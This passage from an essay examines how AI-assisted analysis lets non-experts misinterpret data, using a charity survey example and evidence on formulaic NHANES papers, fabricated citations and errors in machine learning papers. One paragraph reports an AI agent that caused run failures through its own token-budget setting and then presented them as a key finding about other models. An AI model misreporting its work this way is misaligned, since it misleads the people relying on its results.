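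Suppose the charity's participants filled in the survey at its centre, with staff nearby, and the comparison group filled it in at home. People may give happier answers when the staff who helped them are in the room. The gap in the report is then

G = e + b

where e is the programme's true effect and b is the difference made by where people answered. If the programme adds 3 points and the setting adds nothing, G is 3. If the programme does nothing and the setting adds 3 points, G is also 3. Unless the report mentions the setting, it will be word for word the same in both cases, so no reader can tell them apart, however able. The most a checker can do is ask how the charity ran the survey. A good one might well ask, but only somebody who was there can answer.

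The 99s are a little easier because they leave traces. How many of these a checker can find depends on what the manager gives it.

| What the checker has | What it could find |
|---|---|
| The report | More widely spread scores in the programme group, if the report gives the spread |
| The analysis code as well | No step that removes missing answers |
| The data file as well | Forty people with a score of exactly 99 |
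| The codebook as well | That 99 means "no answer" |

Most people would paste the report into a chat, but it is the least useful of the four. It is internally consistent, so an AI checker could pass it without making a mistake of its own.

Access doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise the fault, though. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Much like the charity, GPT-6 Astra treated missing answers as a result, even though it had chosen the setting that caused them.

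The fourth premise is therefore too broad. It appears false for faults that are visible in the text of a clinical trial's report, given how well the best checkers perform. It is still mostly true for faults in how people collected or coded the data, unless somebody supplies information that the report leaves out.

### Confidence signals

Besides flagging possible errors, a tool can show how much confidence each piece of advice deserves, so that users know what to check most carefully. In the 2026 trial with 72 physicians, these confidence signals raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 points. Flawed advice lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians by about twice as much in the earlier trial, though the two trials may not be comparable.

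A physician who sees a low-confidence signal can reconsider the patient's symptoms, but the charity's manager could only worry or find someone to ask. Asking someone would be valuable, though it depends on the signal being low when the tool is wrong. If the signal came from comparing several models' answers, and all of them treated 99 as a score, it would be high, and the manager would conclude that the false gain of 3.9 points was safe to use.

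### Plans, codebooks and statisticians

Fixing the plan in advance removes the freedom to pick a result. Before it has any data, the charity might commit in writing to a single test comparing the average score of everyone who joined with that of the comparison group. If the programme does nothing, the chance of a false gain is then 2.5%, compared with 40% if the charity tests 20 neighbourhoods separately. The manager could follow such a plan, and a trustee could check the report against it line by line, without either of them knowing any statistics.

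Writing the plan, however, takes expertise. A poor plan can commit the charity to a bad choice, such as counting only the people who finished. The plan also has to specify what result would count against the programme, which an AI agent told to favour a hypothesis often left out of its plans. So the charity still needs a methodologist, but at the beginning of the project instead of the end. The plan also won't prevent errors from the 99s unless somebody thinks to include a line about missing answers.

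**Codebook checks** need the least skill. For each column in the analysis, someone finds the values that the codebook lists as non-answers and counts how often each one occurs. In the charity's file, 99 occurs 40 times. An AI tool can do this if it has the codebook, and a clerk could do it with a spreadsheet.

People who don't know that codes exist can use an even simpler check. The manager can look up in the survey software how many people answered the wellbeing question and compare this with the number of scores in the analysis. The software should show 360 answers from the programme group, while the analysis used 400. The manager doesn't need to know what a p-value is to see that the analysis has 40 scores too many.

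Most of the World Bank applicants missed the 99s even though they had the codebook, so making the document available isn't enough. A required count might have helped, because applicants would have had to write down an answer rather than just being told to read carefully, though that is a guess. The check also requires a record of the codes, and the 2014 immigration paper and its supplement didn't provide one for missing incomes. A codebook also can't show that one group answered with staff in the room.

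Review by a statistician covers far more, including the choice of comparison group and whether the people who skipped the question differed from the rest. It is also expensive and far from complete. The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' study overlooked most known errors even though they had the data and code. An AI checker could save the statistician time by reducing the analyses to review from 100 to the 26 it flagged, as long as everyone accepts that the 2 it missed will probably go through.

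The manager still has to help with such a review, because a statistician can't see how the charity ran its survey any better than an AI checker can. Somebody has to hand over the data file and the codebook as well as the report, and explain who filled in the form, where, and what happened when they left a question blank. It is best to have that conversation before the survey goes out, when the charity can still have both groups fill in the form at home. Afterwards, even an excellent statistician may be unable to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of where people filled in the form.

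## What this does to the quality of research

If the argument is right, people believe, use and publish wrong interpretations. Publishing is the easiest of the three to study because it leaves a public record. Researchers have counted formulaic health papers, invented references and objective errors in conference papers, and all three counts have risen in recent years. But fraud and haste also make research worse, so a rise supports the argument only if AI contributed to it and the authors lacked the skill to check their work.

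### A flood of papers from one health survey

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to interview and examine around 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the results, and the latest round has over 700 variables. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that linked a single factor in this survey to a health condition, such as vitamin C intake to depression. Journals published an average of 4 of these papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

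Looking at one factor at a time is a poor way to study a condition with many causes. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could reliably get enough food. The three simpler papers have 30 citations to the thorough one's 2, so a reader or an AI tool that judged by the number of papers and citations would accept their finding.

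Many papers also used only part of the data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on a blood measure of inflammation, 4 used all the available years. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but the papers would look the same if the researchers had picked the years that gave a significant result.

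### Whether 13 or 28 findings survive

Suchak and colleagues then took the 28 papers on depression, all of which reported a p-value below 0.05. To allow for chance findings among so many tests, they used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one at rank k by

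m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) ÷ k

When m is 28, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The papers on muscle mass and on a waist measure both had p = 0.008 and shared ranks 14 and 15, so their corrected value is

0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.059

which is just too high. Only 13 of the 28 findings stayed significant.

That result depends heavily on the choice of correction. The sum in brackets covers any kind of dependence between the tests. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves it out, and all 28 findings then survive, because the largest p-value (0.044) is multiplied by 28 ÷ 28, which leaves it unchanged. However, the true number of tests is almost certainly higher than 28, which counts only the published successes. If researchers had tried 100 factors and published the 28 that worked, Benjamini–Hochberg would also leave 13. Nobody knows how many they tried, so the 13 is best read as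 an illustration of the problem.

### The surge began before ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to have much effect on papers published that year. Suchak and colleagues' totals imply 11 papers in 2021, so the number tripled in 2022 largely without it. The number then grew 2.5-fold in 2023 and, if the pace of the first nine months held, about threefold in 2024. Growth was no faster after ChatGPT than before, though it might have slowed without ChatGPT. But the early numbers are small, and *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), which counted all papers that mention NHANES, dates the break from the earlier trend to 2023.

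Suchak and colleagues didn't test which authors had used AI. Their case rests on the timing and on the availability of tools, including code packages that load NHANES data straight into analysis software. Some of these are older than ChatGPT. In Technology Networks' *AI Tools May Be Weakening the Quality of Published Research*, co-author Spick calls AI "part of a perfect storm", which seems about right.

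Spick and colleagues later counted the papers based on each of 36 health datasets. For nine of the datasets, the number of papers rose well above the forecast from earlier years. These nine had 7,655 papers in total in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. The number of NHANES papers grew 2.4-fold. Some of the excess may be good research, since UK Biobank, one of the nine, has released new data over time.

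The number of papers using the median dataset grew only 1.2-fold. Researchers could have used AI on any of the 36 datasets, so AI alone doesn't explain why use of a few grew so much more. Growth also varied by country. Papers from Pakistan using CDC WONDER, an American public health database, rose from 1 to 553, while the growth in papers using TriNetX, a database of patient records, came mainly from the United States. This looks like groups of authors copying a template that journals had accepted.

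### Mills, career pressure and open data

Some of those groups may be paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) describes mills that use AI to produce fakes for students, scientists and physicians who need publications to advance their careers. James Heathers, who investigates faulty research, found about 200 papers with the same few odd mistakes, such as "Kolmogorovor" for the mathematician Kolmogorov. He suspects that they are variants of one paper sold by a mill, according to *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). A mill that sells a false finding hasn't misinterpreted anything, so its output doesn't support an argument about users who can't check their results.

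Open data make weak papers easy to produce even without AI. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025), an editorial by Arch Mainous, warns that anyone can correlate the survey's variables with one another and keep whatever is significant. With 700 variables there are

700 × 699 ÷ 2 = 244,650

possible pairs. If no variable were related to any other, about 5% of the pairs, or more than 12,000, would still come out significant at the 0.05 level.

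Maupin and colleagues come closest to blaming a lack of skill. They use "epistemic trespassing" to describe researchers working, perhaps with AI's help, in a field they know only superficially. Such researchers may not know that diet could explain the vitamin D result, or that someone has already published it. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that duplicated one another's topics, 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. Six papers published within a year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to kidney disease.

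Some duplication happens by chance. The total number of NHANES papers doubled over those two years, which would roughly quadruple the number of chance duplicates if authors chose topics at random. The actual increase in duplicates was about 17-fold. Trespassing could account for part of the rest, but so could mills that reuse a topic on purpose, and Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism from their count. Spick and colleagues likewise can't distinguish a mill from many individuals working separately with chatbots.

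In *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), Frontiers, which published 22% of the 341 papers, cautions against blaming AI. It has an obvious stake in this, but its research integrity manager fairly points out that many of the authors are probably well-meaning people in a system that rewards output. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, also warn against mistaking a lack of expertise for bad intent.

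Publication counts from 2025 onwards are harder to interpret because publishers have changed their rules. Ide and Nakayama report that *PLOS One* now rejects 94% of such papers, up from 40%, which they think may be too strict. 康 (2026) writes in a Taiwanese news report, *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, that Frontiers turned down more than 12,000 papers based on simple queries of public data in one year, over 3,000 of them using NHANES. Any drop in the number of these papers published may only reflect more rejections by editors.

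### References to papers that don't exist

AI is a more convincing cause of invented references. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces much of the text. The team's program compared the details of 97.1 million references that had identifiers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, with PubMed's records for those identifiers. An AI model then screened out mismatches caused by formatting slips, and the program searched four databases for the remaining references. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained the cited paper.

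The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with fabricated references rose tenfold. The widely reported twelvefold rise seems to be in the number of fabricated references, which grew faster because some papers have several. Even in 2026, the program found none in more than 99.6% of papers. It probably missed some because it skipped references without a PubMed identifier, and the team didn't measure how many.

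The rate of fake references was flat through 2023 and jumped from mid-2024, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. That is roughly when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have started to appear. The fakes also look like a chatbot's work. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgical paper in which 60% of the 30 references checked didn't exist, though each fake fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Topaz's team couldn't establish the cause and lists paper mills and changes in journal indexing as other possibilities. But paper mills use AI too, so AI could still have caused much of the rise.

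There is much less reason to blame invented references on a lack of skill, since anyone can search for a title without knowing surgery. An author who submits 18 of them hasn't checked them, and an expert can be just as careless as a novice.

Rock-Torcivia reports that publishers had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the affected papers, and none because of the fake references. The affected papers include 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, the kinds of study that clinical guidelines rely on most.

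### Errors in machine learning papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had GPT-5 look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text, in 2,500 published machine learning papers. At NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, the average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The researchers reviewed 316 of the reported errors by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The checker also caught 60% of 90 errors that they had planted. If both rates hold generally, the true average for 2025 is about

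5.9 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 8.2

errors per paper, compared with 5.3 for 2021. Most of the errors were minor.

Part of the rise may come from longer files. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main document in 2024–2025, so the checker had more text to process. However, errors also increased when it processed only the first ten pages. At ICLR, a similar conference where the main document has generally included appendices over this period, the average rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025.

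Bianchi and colleagues point to deadlines and overloaded reviewers as causes of the errors. Submissions to ICLR, for example, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. Nothing in the study links the errors to AI use. The study also didn't measure how skilled the papers' authors were, and people who publish at these conferences are presumably mostly specialists.

Better detection can't easily explain any of these trends, because each team applied the same search to every year. It does explain why so many old problems are coming to light now. Some kinds of error were also increasing long before chatbots. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) examined 20,621 papers from 1995 to 2014 and found problem images in 3.8%, with a marked rise over the last decade of that period.

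### Why wrong starting points escape the count

Topaz's program could check 97 million references without interpreting any of the papers, because databases list which papers exist. There is no such database for what every number in every data file means, so somebody has to open the charity's codebook to discover that its 99s were missing answers. For most published studies, nobody outside the team ever makes that kind of check.

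Suppose that 1,000 papers contain fake references and another 1,000 contain a wrong starting point. If searches find 90% of the papers with fake references and 2% of those with a wrong starting point, the counts will be 900 and 20. A reader would conclude that fake references are the bigger problem, even though the two are equally common.

One of the two faults could even become rarer as the other becomes more common. A tool that looks up every reference will invent fewer of them, but it may still treat 99 as a score. Elisabeth Bik, who now advises on research integrity, told reporters that invented references used to reveal that a paper was written by AI, and that current tools can produce papers with no visible faults, according to 康. A fall in fake references would then be a sign of better tools but little evidence of whether the findings are sound.

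Bianchi and colleagues' count has a similar gap, because they told the checker to ignore choices of experimental design. The checker could report a wrong formula but not an unsuitable comparison group. It did catch one paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. It had no search tool, so it must have learned the right figure in training, and it couldn't catch a similar error about a private survey that way.

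### Research inside companies

Most unskilled users probably never submit anything to a journal. The charity's manager would send the false gain to the trustees, so no audit of published papers would include it. An October 2026 article in Observer describes the same situation in business, where a manager with no research training can now design a survey, run it and present the results in an afternoon. The article's example of an easily caught error is a Deloitte report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent sources. Sending a survey to the wrong customers is harder to catch, because every number in the report can still be correct.

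The article reports a survey of 154 American corporate research staff by Knit, which sells research software. Ninety-two percent said that people outside their research departments were producing and acting on AI findings with no oversight of the methods. Ninety percent said they spent about seven hours a week fixing AI output before senior leaders saw it.

This evidence comes from a vendor, and the respondents' jobs depend on the idea that research needs specialists. The 92% is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a respondent could truthfully agree after seeing one colleague do this once. The survey recorded what staff had noticed and did not test whether any finding was wrong. Still, it covers the people this argument is about, and none of the larger and more careful counts do.

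### Producing more while understanding less

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett have a different concern, which would remain even if AI tools stopped making mistakes. In the Scientific American interview *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, they argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. People tend to feel that they know something when someone in their community knows it, and Messeri and Crockett expect the same to happen with AI. The charity's manager might read a fluent explanation of the p-value and feel that they understood the analysis.

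They also expect AI to narrow the range of questions that scientists in a field study. If it speeds up only some kinds of research, scientists will do more of those kinds and may come to mistake them for the whole field. The NHANES papers fit this description well. Most apply the same method to the same simple question, although the 169 factors and 138 conditions they cover make the research look broad. The surge began before chatbots, though, so AI can't be the only thing that narrows a field in this way.

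They also worry that AI will replace a variety of human thinkers with a few models. Suppose 1,000 analysts each have a 5% chance of misreading a code in a popular dataset. About 50 will get it wrong, and the other 950 will contradict them. If all 1,000 rely on one model that has a 5% chance of always misreading the code, the expected number of wrong analyses is still 50, but either none or all of them will be wrong. If all are wrong, no paper disagrees, so nobody has a reason to check how the code was read.

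This is an argument about what could happen, and the interview offers little evidence of how often it does. Crockett, who uses machine learning in research, also accepts that AI lets scientists ask questions they couldn't ask before.

### Errors that AI has found

AI can also improve the literature, which is the best reply to Messeri and Crockett. A researcher who doesn't understand every source can still benefit if a machine finds mistakes in those sources. Qazinform reports that an AI model helped the chemist Pios find boiling-point errors, including measurements from century-old studies that modern reference works had copied. Other people had based their work on those values for decades. The variety among human researchers hadn't exposed the errors, because everyone was using the same table.

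Bianchi and colleagues' checker cost less than $0.50 per paper, and of the 207 corrections it proposed for confirmed errors, 157 were right. Authors can also use such tools before they publish. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML, another machine learning conference, 35% said that Google's checking tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% ran extra experiments because of its feedback.

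Agents can go further and rerun the research. Qazinform describes a study of 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML in 2026, in which agents extracted the main claims and repeated the experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Some of the failures may be due to the agents' mistakes or missing materials rather than false findings, so someone who knows the field still has to work out the cause of each.
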